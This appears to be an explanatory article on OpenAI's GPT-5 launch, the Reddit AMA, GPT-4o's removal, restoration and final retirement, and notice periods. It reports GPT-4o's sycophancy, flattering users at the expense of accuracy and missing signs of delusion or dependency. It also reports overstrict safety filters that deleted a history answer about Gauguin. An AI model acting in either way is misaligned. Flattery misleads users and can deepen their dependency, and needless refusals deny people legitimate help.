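# The r/ChatGPT GPT-5 AMA and OpenAI's reinstatement of GPT-4o

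## What did OpenAI remove from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and why?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a new family of AI models, and began removing eight older models from its chatbot, ChatGPT. They included GPT-4o, the model most people had used for more than a year. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and members of the GPT-5 team took users' questions in an "Ask me anything" (AMA) thread on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Users filled the thread with demands for GPT-4o's return, and during the session Altman agreed to bring it back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan.

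The dispute is hard to understand without distinguishing the chatbot from the model. ChatGPT is the application, which includes the chat window, the saved conversations and the settings. A language model behind it writes the replies, and OpenAI can replace that model without changing how the window looks. Two models may differ in knowledge, tone, reply length and how readily they agree, and somebody who talks to ChatGPT every day will notice these differences.

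### GPT-4o and its manner

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model handles text, images and sound. It was free to use and was the default, the model that answered unless the user picked another. It remained the default for 451 days, from its release to the day GPT-5 took over, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), an independent researcher's study of the protest. No other default had lasted as long, leaving aside ChatGPT's first model.

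OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 that was supposed to make it more intuitive and collaborative, and another on 25 April that made it more proactive in guiding conversations. Four days later, OpenAI withdrew the April update because it had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's launch post for the new model, calls this effect unintentional and describes the company's work since then to reduce it.

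OpenAI was still uneasy after the rollback. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, it conceded in a post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that GPT-4o had at times fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would soon stop giving direct answers to questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, and would instead help users think them through.

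Yet the flattery that worried OpenAI was close to, though not the same as, the warmth that people liked. OpenAI (2026) recalled that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and had relied on the model for creative work when it announced the model's final retirement. In the GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI admitted that users may enjoy a model less when it is trained to flatter less. It reported that the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to draw them out, and said that GPT-5 would use fewer emojis and be "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. As a partial replacement, it offered four preset personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, of which Listener was the warm one.

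### The model picker and the router

GPT-4o was the first option in ChatGPT's model picker, where paying users could choose a different model for each conversation. By the summer of 2025, the models' names were hard to tell apart. GPT-4o and o4-mini, for instance, were different kinds of model. The o-series (o3, o4-mini) consisted of reasoning models, which worked through a problem at length before answering, making them slower but better at hard questions. Models with "GPT" in the name answered straight away.

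"We hate the model picker as much as you do," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) copied. Altman planned to merge the GPT and o-series models into one system, GPT-5, that would know when to think for a long time. He also said o3 would not be released on its own, though OpenAI did release it that way in April. People who followed Altman closely therefore had six months' warning that the picker might go, but he had not written that the models on it would disappear the day GPT-5 arrived.

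Besides being annoying, the confusion meant that many people never touched the menu, as Willison points out, so they stayed with GPT-4o and missed a year of progress in the reasoning models.

OpenAI's remedy was the router, software that estimates what each message calls for and sends it to a suitable model. It considers the type of conversation, the complexity of the problem, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction from the user, such as a request to think hard. Most questions go to a fast model, and the rest go to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. Once a user reaches their plan's usage limit, a smaller "mini" version takes over. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the technical document that accompanied the launch, OpenAI continues to train the router on data about when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and how often the answers prove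 correct.

Free users had tight message limits. *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*, a launch-day article on the technology site BGR, lists ten GPT-5 messages every five hours and one GPT-5 Thinking message a day. Plus subscribers had 80 GPT-5 messages every three hours and 200 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week. Messages that the router automatically sent to the reasoning model did not count toward the 200.

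Paying users kept a reduced picker that still let them choose GPT-5 Thinking by hand. The router broke for part of launch day, as Altman acknowledged in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Willison saw at once that even a working router would make results less predictable for people who had learned each model's habits, because replies can differ a great deal depending on which model answers.

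### What went, and who kept it

OpenAI published the list of retired models in its release notes on launch day but later removed it. devicebase (2025), a site that tracks software updates, kept a copy, and Willison quoted the same passage the day after launch. Old conversations remained available and reopened in whichever GPT-5 model OpenAI considered the nearest equivalent.

| Model removed | Kind | In ChatGPT since | Old chats opened in |
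|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | non-reasoning | May 2024 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.5 | non-reasoning | February 2025 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | non-reasoning | May 2025 | GPT-5 |
| o4-mini and o4-mini-high | reasoning | April 2025 | GPT-5 |
| o3 | reasoning | April 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking |
| o3-pro | reasoning | June 2025 | GPT-5 Pro |

Some of these models were recent additions, including o3-pro, which OpenAI had added only 58 days earlier. The replacements also matched the old models less closely than the table suggests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* reproduces the system card's list of successors, in which a small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, replaces o4-mini. In ChatGPT, however, an o4-mini conversation reopened in plain GPT-5, and the router determined whether any reasoning took place. ChatGPT's voice mode continued to run on GPT-4o.

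OpenAI removed the old models without a notice period. It switched accounts to GPT-5 in batches over a day or two, and each account lost the old models when it was switched. Some viewers may have seen the first sign of the removal in the launch demonstration, in which, according to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

This was partly a break with custom. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, it gave 20 days' notice. In the same 7 August notes that listed the eight models, it gave users of an old voice feature 30 days. But it had replaced o1-pro with o3-pro, and GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini, on the day it announced each change. GPT-4 is the closer precedent for GPT-4o, because o1-pro was a specialist's tool and GPT-4o mini was a fallback.

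The removal did not affect developers, who reach OpenAI's models through the API, a paid interface for building the models into other software. GPT-4o stayed in the API with no removal date set, and the API also offered the version that ChatGPT used, called chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI removes models from the API on a published schedule, sometimes with long notice. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, the company gave developers six months' warning in June 2026 that it would shut down some image models. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, Benj Edwards's (2025) article in the technology publication Ars Technica, points out that developers get advance notice, while ChatGPT's consumers had none.

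OpenAI also eased the change for business customers. On a page for workplace users, also titled *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), it told customers on the Team plan that they could keep using GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 for 60 days. Enterprise administrators could switch the older models back on for their staff. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, would keep their existing model for the same 60 days. OpenAI last edited that page on 8 August, the day of the protest, but it probably did not add the concession then, because BGR's article had already reported a setting for older models on the Team and Enterprise plans.

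It is less clear whether Pro, the $200-a-month individual plan, lost the older models. BGR, working from an OpenAI support document, reported that Pro was among the plans that would keep them through the new setting, and that only Free and Plus would lose them. A follow-up guide, BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade*, confirms that OpenAI had said so before the backlash. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can enable a setting to continue accessing legacy models* mentions the setting without limiting it to any plan. However, OpenAI's release notes listed the retirements without an exception for Pro, and in 2026 the company said it had restored GPT-4o after hearing from "Plus and Pro users", which suggests that some Pro users had lost it. Most likely, OpenAI promised Pro subscribers the setting, but some did not have it or did not find it in the first days. Free and Plus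 users clearly lost every older model they had been able to use.

### The reasons OpenAI gave, and the ones others suspected

OpenAI says it removed the older models to make ChatGPT simpler. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the decision five days after the launch in an interview with Alex Heath for The Verge, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and the vast majority used only the default model. Turley argued that having to work out which model suits which question was "really cognitively overwhelming" for the average person, and said users had repeatedly asked OpenAI to choose for them. He added that it "definitely wasn't a cost thing."

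Altman had promised the same simplification in February, so OpenAI did not invent this reason afterward. Simplicity is a good reason to introduce a new default and a router, but a poor reason to delete the alternatives, because a setting that few people open does not complicate ChatGPT for everyone else. OpenAI had built such a setting for its business customers, but Plus subscribers did not have it on 7 August. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that Turley even compared ChatGPT with Apple's macOS, which is easy to use on the surface but has a command line underneath for anyone who wants it.

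Many users suspected that OpenAI was trying to save money. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a sense among some of them that the router now sent all their queries to cheaper and less capable models. Some circumstantial evidence supports the suspicion. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5 Thinking outperformed o3 with 50–80% less output, which means less computing per answer. Altman named affordability among the main aims of GPT-5. When the older models came back, OpenAI reserved GPT-4.5 for Pro users "due to GPUs", the chips on which the models run. Computing costs did affect which models OpenAI offered to whom, but this evidence concerns o3 and GPT-4.5 and does not show that OpenAI dropped GPT-4o to save money. Turley's denial is direct testimony, though he is an interested party.

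Windows Central's writer suggested a different commercial motive, that OpenAI may have removed GPT-4o to sell subscriptions. The theory fits the restoration, which put the model behind a $20 payment, better than it fits the removal, because paying $20 on launch day did not give users GPT-4o either.

OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for removing GPT-4o, although it had just written about delusion and dependency. Its conduct also counts against the idea that it wanted to keep the model away from the public. It left GPT-4o in voice mode, where ordinary users would go on talking to it, and within a day it had agreed to return the text version to Plus subscribers.

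None of these motives required OpenAI to act overnight. The closest thing to an explanation for the haste is Turley's remark to Heath that the "level of attachment" to GPT-4o was a surprise. OpenAI seems to have given no notice because it did not expect many people to need it.

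## What did users ask in the AMA, and what did OpenAI answer?

OpenAI planned the AMA before it knew how users would react to GPT-5. The thread's title, "GPT-5 AMA with OpenAI's Sam Altman and some of the GPT-5 team", suggests an ordinary launch event. By Friday 8 August, users had filled r/ChatGPT, a forum that OpenAI does not run, with posts calling the new model "horrible" and a "disaster", according to Creative Collaboration's *GPT-5 is getting panned on Reddit as Sam Altman preps for AMA* (2025).

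The same article gives the starting time as 2 p.m. This was evidently Eastern Time, or 11 a.m. in California, because Altman was answering questions before noon there. Users began posting before the start. Willison published his post about the thread apparently at 10:52 a.m. in California, and it already cited the thread as an illustration of how unhappy people were to lose GPT-4o.

TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reports that several researchers and engineers joined Altman. Reporters quoted Altman's answers and left out his colleagues', so the public knows OpenAI's side almost entirely in his words. The omission matters less for the promises, which only Altman could make, than for technical questions about the model, which the people who built it could have answered in more detail.

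### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Altman went from a vague reply to a commitment within about an hour. One user asked OpenAI to keep both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 alongside GPT-5, citing their distinct personalities and creative rhythms. Altman replied that OpenAI was "looking into this now." Another user wrote, "BRING BACK 4o GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend." Altman called it an "evocative image" and said he was "working on something now." He probably had not yet decided to bring 4o back. A CNET report excerpted in APH Networks' *After User Backlash, OpenAI Is Bringing Back Older ChatGPT Models* quotes the same comment and describes OpenAI as still "looking at" giving Plus subscribers the option.

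Altman made the commitment at about 11:54 a.m. Pacific time, going by the note Willison added to his post six minutes later. A user had asked why OpenAI was getting rid of GPT-4o and the other variants "when we all have unique communication styles", and asked for them back. Altman thanked users for the feedback "(and the passion!)" and wrote of GPT-4o: "we are going to bring it back for plus users." He granted the request, at least for GPT-4o, but his reply did not explain why OpenAI had removed the models or why it had done so overnight.

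This was a firm promise about one model for one group of customers, but it did not include a date for the model's return or a commitment to how long it would stay. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to keep the model, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying the company was still trying to "gather more data on the tradeoffs." He did not say how much usage would be enough. People who wanted to keep GPT-4o therefore had a reason to keep using it, but could not know whether enough others were doing the same.

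Altman made a weaker commitment on GPT-4.1, saying OpenAI would bring it back only if there was "enough demand" from Plus subscribers, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'*. CNET also found users in the thread who preferred GPT-4.5, but Altman did not mention that model in his commitment.

He also promised nothing to people who used ChatGPT for free. They made up about 98% of its users, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. GPT-4o had been their default too, so the concession left out most of the people who had lost the model, though many of them may not have noticed or minded.

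### Why GPT-5 seemed "dumber"

Altman blamed part of GPT-5's poor first impression on a "sev" (engineers' shorthand for a serious incident) on launch day. He wrote that the autoswitcher, his name for the router, had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber." He promised that it would seem smarter "starting today."

He did not explain how one led to the other. Most likely, without a working router, ChatGPT sent hard questions to the fast model that needed the reasoning model. Users would then have been judging GPT-5 by its weaker model without knowing it, because ChatGPT did not make clear which model had answered.

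In a post on X the same day, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also announced changes to the router's "decision boundary". This boundary determines whether a message goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. Setting the bar for reasoning too high gives instant and possibly wrong answers to problems that need several steps of working, while setting it too low wastes users' time and OpenAI's computing power on simple questions. Altman said the changes should help users "get the right model more often", but not whether more or fewer messages would go to the reasoning model. Presumably more would, since users were complaining about stupid answers.

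Even with the outage fixed, the router could still choose badly. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access to GPT-5, called the router "somewhat arbitrary" about what counted as a hard problem. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Mollick reports that it judged a problem easy around two-thirds of the time. Altman also promised two changes that would help, making it clearer which model was answering and making it easier to turn on thinking manually. He set no date for either, but both were specific enough for users to check later.

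The outage plausibly explains some of the wrong answers people posted. VentureBeat mentions one user who showed GPT-5 failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, a mistake that a reasoning model is more likely to avoid. It is harder to tell how much of the disappointment the outage explains. thezvi warns that it was often unclear whether people were reacting to the fast model, the reasoning model or the router, and OpenAI was changing the router and the limits at the same time.

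The router outage is a much weaker excuse for the complaints about GPT-5's manner, because OpenAI had chosen that manner and repairing the router would not change it. Altman said in the session that GPT-5 wrote better than earlier models, and asked whether users felt the same. Several disagreed, calling it "sterile" and "much worse" and saying it answered "briefly and dryly", according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*.

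### Usage limits and a plan for heavy users

Plus subscribers complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are not happy with GPT-5 launch* reports that subscribers particularly objected to the caps on reasoning models because they had also just lost o4-mini and o4-mini-high, which they considered more reliable.

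Altman's answer was almost as firm as the one on GPT-4o. He said OpenAI would double the GPT-5 limits for Plus users, to 160 messages every three hours, as it finished the rollout. He did not specify whether the doubling also covered the weekly cap on GPT-5 Thinking, which mattered most to people who missed the old reasoning models. He also said API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours.

Some users wanted no limits at all. Altman agreed that OpenAI "should have something unlimited" for heavy users, according to *‘We Hear You’* (Ticong, 2025). His comment did not include a plan to offer it.

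Another user asked whether OpenAI would add a plan between the $20 Plus and $200 Pro subscriptions, saying that Plus offered too little for some people who worked alone and Pro was "overkill." Altman replied, "Yes we will do something here," but gave no price, date or description. OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadasi megjegyzesek* (2026), the Hungarian page of its release notes, lists a $100-a-month Pro plan alongside the $200 one in September 2026. The Reddit request may have had little to do with the new plan, since a company has obvious commercial reasons to sell one at that price.

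### The launch charts

Users also asked about the charts in the launch livestream, some of which had bars drawn at the wrong heights. In one, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) also points out a chart about deception in which the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

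Altman readily admitted the chart errors. He wrote that the numbers on one slide were right and the bars wrong, while "on another slide we screwed up numbers." He said staff had been working late and were very tired, and "human error got in the way." Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* notes that readers had to take his word that people, rather than an AI model, had made the mistake. Tiredness is a believable explanation, since errors this easy to see would be a strange way to deceive an audience. Some viewers were suspicious because the charts had made GPT-5 look better than it was.

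Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's written launch post contained incorrect charts. Altman said the post and the system card were accurate, according to VentureBeat, but Tech.co reports that OpenAI had edited the post to correct its charts.

### Safety filters

Many users complained that ChatGPT's safety filters, which flag or block messages that may break OpenAI's rules, were too strict. The problem was older than GPT-5. One user said that during a discussion about history, ChatGPT flagged and deleted a response about the painter Paul Gauguin, apparently because of Gauguin's sexual conduct. When the user wrote back to clarify, ChatGPT flagged that message too.

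Altman sympathized but committed to very little. He wrote, "Yeah, we will continue to improve this," and called it "a legit hard thing" because the lines are often blurry. TechRadar reports that he said OpenAI wanted to allow "very wide latitude" and that people should not "get banned for learning". He stated these principles without naming a rule that OpenAI would change or saying what would happen to messages like the one about Gauguin, so users could not tell whether he had kept his word. The subject came up again at OpenAI's later AMA on GPT-5.1, where The Decoder found that community frustration centered on safety controls. Staff answered only a small fraction of the more than 1,200 comments.

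### Whose opinions the thread recorded

The AMA is good evidence that many people cared intensely about GPT-4o. One observer, whom thezvi quotes, was surprised that the thread was "mostly people begging for gpt-4o back" because of its personality, and TechRadar called the model's return the biggest recurring theme. The AMA is also good evidence of what Altman was willing to concede in public, but it cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users wanted GPT-4o back.

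People chose to join the Friday morning thread, and those who liked GPT-5 or had not noticed the change had little reason to. Reddit's voting system raises the comments that other participants like, and reporters pick the vivid ones. "Dead friend" is a memorable phrase, but TechRadar describes most of the requests as more subdued. Ticong reports that some users announced they had canceled their subscriptions, but only OpenAI could know how many did.

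People wanted GPT-4o back for different reasons. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and other long conversations, and who said the change affected their ability to work. This complaint is partly about GPT-4o as a tool and partly about how it spoke, and counting the comments that demanded GPT-4o would not separate the two.

Some of the best-known protests were posted on Reddit outside the AMA, though Altman may well have read them. Platformer quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" and credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Gizmodo's *It Took Just 24 Hours of Complaints* draws on other r/ChatGPT posts, including one by a subscriber who had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic, o3-pro for research and GPT-4.5 for writing. Bringing back GPT-4o would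 have restored only one of those four models.

Opinion was more divided elsewhere. The economist Tyler Cowen called himself "a big fan" of GPT-5, and thezvi found that his followers on X, a fairly technical group, were split roughly evenly. Neither is a sample of the public. OpenAI, which could see how people used ChatGPT, later said the feedback that led it to bring back GPT-4o came from only "a subset" of its Plus and Pro users, but didn't say how large the subset was.

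Altman estimated in August 2025 that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*. He did not publish the data behind the estimate. This is the nearest figure from that month for how many people preferred GPT-4o, but it covers a narrower group, because a person can prefer GPT-4o without having an unhealthy attachment to it. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be seven million people, so a far smaller group could fill a Reddit thread many times over and still be a tiny minority of users.

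## What did OpenAI restore and promise, and did the promise hold?

In the AMA on Friday 8 August, Altman agreed to bring back GPT-4o, as Willison (2025) recorded that day, and the model returned to ChatGPT over the weekend. Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry* makes it sound as if OpenAI changed its mind over the weekend, because it describes Altman spending those days on social media trying to calm users.

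### The restoration

According to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*, Plus subscribers at first had to turn on a "show legacy models" option in the settings to see GPT-4o, so anyone who never opened the settings would have seen no change.

On Sunday 10 August, Altman also announced higher limits. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models In Updated* (2025) reports that Plus subscribers would get 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week, 15 times as many as before, in addition to the doubled GPT-5 limit he had promised in the AMA.

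OpenAI announced the larger change in a post on X on Tuesday 12 August, which some copies date 13 August because it was already Wednesday in UTC. GPT-4o returned to the model picker by default for all paying users, which VentureBeat lists as the Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI also renamed the legacy-models toggle "Show additional models" and used it to add o3, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and a small reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking mini. VentureBeat says the toggle was on by default. Altman mentioned only that it existed, and BGR's writer had already switched on the old version, so that writer's menu doesn't show what the default was.

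OpenAI restored GPT-4.5 only for Pro users. Plus subscribers, who had been able to use it before the GPT-5 launch, never got it back. Free users got none of the older models and no higher limits.

The same update let paying users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5. Auto left the choice to the router, Fast answered at once, and Thinking took longer. This fulfilled Altman's promise in the AMA to make thinking easier to turn on manually. After 3,000 Thinking messages in a week, subscribers could continue with the mini version.

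BGR took the new options as a sign that OpenAI's plan for a single model that automatically reasons when needed was not working as intended. Altman still expected most people to stay on Auto. But five days after OpenAI had tried to remove the need to choose a model, a Plus subscriber who switched on the toggle could choose from four versions of GPT-5 and four older models.

### The promise, and the first strain on it

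In his 12 August post, Altman also wrote of GPT-4o, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Users would later judge OpenAI by this promise. He did not say how many days' notice OpenAI would give or guarantee that it would keep the model until a particular date. Turley made a broader commitment in his interview with Heath, saying OpenAI had to give people "some level of predictability when there's a major change."

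The first dispute came about six weeks later, in late September, when subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some of their replies came from a different model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Turley responded that OpenAI had begun testing "a new safety routing system". When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. Switching happened message by message, so the next reply could come from GPT-4o again. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

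According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October the company updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to better recognize and respond to signs of distress. It then began sending sensitive conversations there instead of to the reasoning model whenever the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, including GPT-4o. OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, and more quickly.

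OpenAI had a serious reason for doing this. It had already admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or dependency, and a person in acute distress is probably better off with a model trained for the situation. But many people wanted GPT-4o for emotional conversations. In a press release, #keep4o (2026), the user movement that campaigned for the model, alleges that the router reacted to any personal language, even without signs of distress. It cites an "independent technical analysis" without identifying it. The complaint is at least partly plausible, because Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than crises.

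The routing did not break the promise of notice, since OpenAI had not retired GPT-4o. But it was in tension with another promise from the AMA, to make it clearer which model was answering. Turley said OpenAI had mentioned its plans beforehand, but many users evidently learned from changes in their replies that the system was running.

### Fifteen days

Altman discussed GPT-4o's future again in a livestreamed Q&A on 28 October 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI live blog*, which calls the model "ChatGPT-4.0", reports that he said it was not healthy for minors but that OpenAI had no current plans to retire it. He also said he wanted people to have the models they preferred. His remarks would have reassured a subscriber wondering whether to keep relying on GPT-4o, although they did not commit OpenAI to keeping it.

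On 18 November, OpenAI told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, from the API on 17 February 2026, according to its deprecations page. VentureBeat noted at the time that this raised questions about how long GPT-4o would remain in ChatGPT. According to #keep4o, an OpenAI spokesperson said there was no schedule for removing it from ChatGPT.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It had already announced that GPT-5 would go on the same date. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because hardly anyone still chose it and because newer models had taken on what its users liked, with better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI also wrote, "We'll always be clear about what's changing and when."

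OpenAI kept to the date. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was 64 days after the announcement, so workplaces had much longer to adjust than individuals, as they had in August.

| Model | Removed from | Announced | Removal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | April 2025 | April 2025 | 20 days |
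| GPT-4o, first removal | ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | from 7 August 2025 | none |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | ChatGPT | 19 November 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 90 days promised |
| GPT-4o, second removal | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

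Fifteen days' notice is hard to describe as plenty. It was less than OpenAI had given for GPT-4, before it made the promise, and half what it later gave for GPT-4.5. Low usage does not explain the difference, because OpenAI also described GPT-4.5 and o3 as models with "limited usage" when it retired them. In *31 posts tagged “gpt-5”*, Willison called even the 90 days for GPT-5 Pro "a pretty fast deprecation cycle".

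The difference in notice given to developers and consumers is especially awkward for OpenAI because it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and chatgpt-4o-latest from the API only four days apart. Developers had 91 days to prepare. OpenAI may not have settled on the ChatGPT date by November, but if it had, it could have told consumers when it told developers. A Plus subscriber who paid for a month on 28 January lost GPT-4o about halfway through that month.

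Altman had warned people from the start that GPT-4o might not stay when he said in the AMA that OpenAI would watch usage. OpenAI recalled in its January announcement that users had asked for more time to move their work to other models, and the six months that GPT-4o stayed were a fair amount of time for that. But people can plan around a removal only when they know the date, and as late as October, Altman was saying that no removal was planned.

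OpenAI therefore kept its promise only in the narrowest sense. It warned people before it removed GPT-4o, which it had not done in August 2025, but it gave them less warning than most people would expect from "plenty of notice." #keep4o called the 15 days' notice a breach of the pledge, and the campaign has the stronger argument on this point.

### What 0.1% of users means

OpenAI supported its decision by saying that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) and other reports repeated the figure. It may well be accurate, but it is a poor measure of the model's popularity among people who could use it, because nearly all of ChatGPT's users were free users, who could not select GPT-4o.

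A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It needs three assumptions:

- ChatGPT has 100 million users on a given day, the estimate that Fortune (2026) used to convert 0.1% into about 100,000 people.
- 2% of them pay. This follows from Zvi Mowshowitz's August 2025 figure for free users.
- Every paying user can select GPT-4o, and nobody else can.

On these assumptions, 2 million people could have chosen GPT-4o and 100,000 of them, or 5%, did. This percentage doesn't depend on the total number of users, because 0.1% divided by 2% is 5%.

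GPT-4o's share among subscribers, who could choose it, depends heavily on how many daily users pay. Subscribers probably open ChatGPT more often than free users, so they likely make up more than 2% of the people using it on any one day. If they were 5% of daily users, GPT-4o's share among them would be 2%. If they were 10%, it would be 1%. The true figure could lie outside the range of 2% to 10%, but anywhere within it, GPT-4o's share among subscribers was 10 to 50 times OpenAI's figure.

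The number of people is even less certain. #keep4o applied the 0.1% to about 800 million users, which would be 800,000 people, eight times Fortune's estimate. OpenAI did not say how many daily users it was counting, or whether it included only people active that day.

A daily figure also counts people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week only on the days they used it. Choosing the model took some effort. A petition of 2 February complained that ChatGPT had been moving users to GPT-5 for months and that they had to switch back by hand, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

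OpenAI could have published a more useful number by reporting free and Plus users separately, as Altman had done for daily use of reasoning models in an August 2025 post that Willison (2025) copied. That share had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus users. A combined figure would have hidden how differently the two groups behaved. If the 5% figure is about right, GPT-4o's share in its last weeks was not far below the 7% that all reasoning models together had among Plus users before GPT-5.

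Still, #keep4o goes too far in calling the 0.1% a "manufactured statistic". OpenAI also said that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and the calculation doesn't contradict that. Even at 5%, 19 out of 20 paying users were choosing something else on a given day. Low usage better supports retiring GPT-4o eventually than retiring it in 15 days, because 100,000 people is a large group to move that quickly.

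### GPT-4o in the API, and what the campaign asks for now

GPT-4o still runs in the API, but OpenAI has set a date for removing it there too. In January 2026 the company said nothing was changing in the API "at this time". On 22 April it gave developers six months' notice that the original version, from May 2024, would shut down on 23 October, according to its deprecations page. On 14 October it announced that the last two general-purpose versions, from August and November 2024, would follow on 14 January 2027. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (Digital Matters, 2026) found that OpenAI's page still listed that date on 26 November. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, a newer model.

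This time the notice is 92 days, and OpenAI has a written minimum. It promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and three months for specialized variants, such as versions tuned for chat or coding. The two remaining versions of GPT-4o look like generally available models, and the page gives no safety or compliance reason for shorter notice. Six months' notice would have kept them running until mid-April 2027. On 30 October, a developer started a thread on OpenAI's forum complaining that the shutdown came "without required notice", and the complaint seems justified under OpenAI's published rule.

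The API was never a full substitute for people who missed GPT-4o in ChatGPT. They needed other software to use it, and after February they could no longer get the version they knew. The two remaining versions predate OpenAI's March 2025 update, so they lack whatever it added to the model's manner.

Perhaps for this reason, the campaign has turned from access to preservation. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without OpenAI. The coalition argued that OpenAI, in its own safety assessment, had rated GPT-4o a low risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It asked OpenAI, if it was not ready to decide, to at least promise not to delete the model.

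On 7 October, a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed an "archival release". OpenAI would adopt a policy for preserving retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable license, but it could keep the training data, training methods and internal tools private. Anthropic, a rival company, set a partial precedent in November 2025 when it promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to publish them.

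Support for these requests is hard to gauge. 凤凰网 reports that a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API, started in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. The February petition for an open release had 472. OpenAI had not replied to the campaign's requests by that date. Three days later, it announced the January shutdown.

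## Why did OpenAI reverse so quickly, and was it right to?

Altman explained the reversal in several posts on X after the AMA. In one that thezvi copied, he wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways. In another, which Platformer quotes, he said people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies. He also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their workflows, so strictly speaking he apologized only for disrupting people's work.

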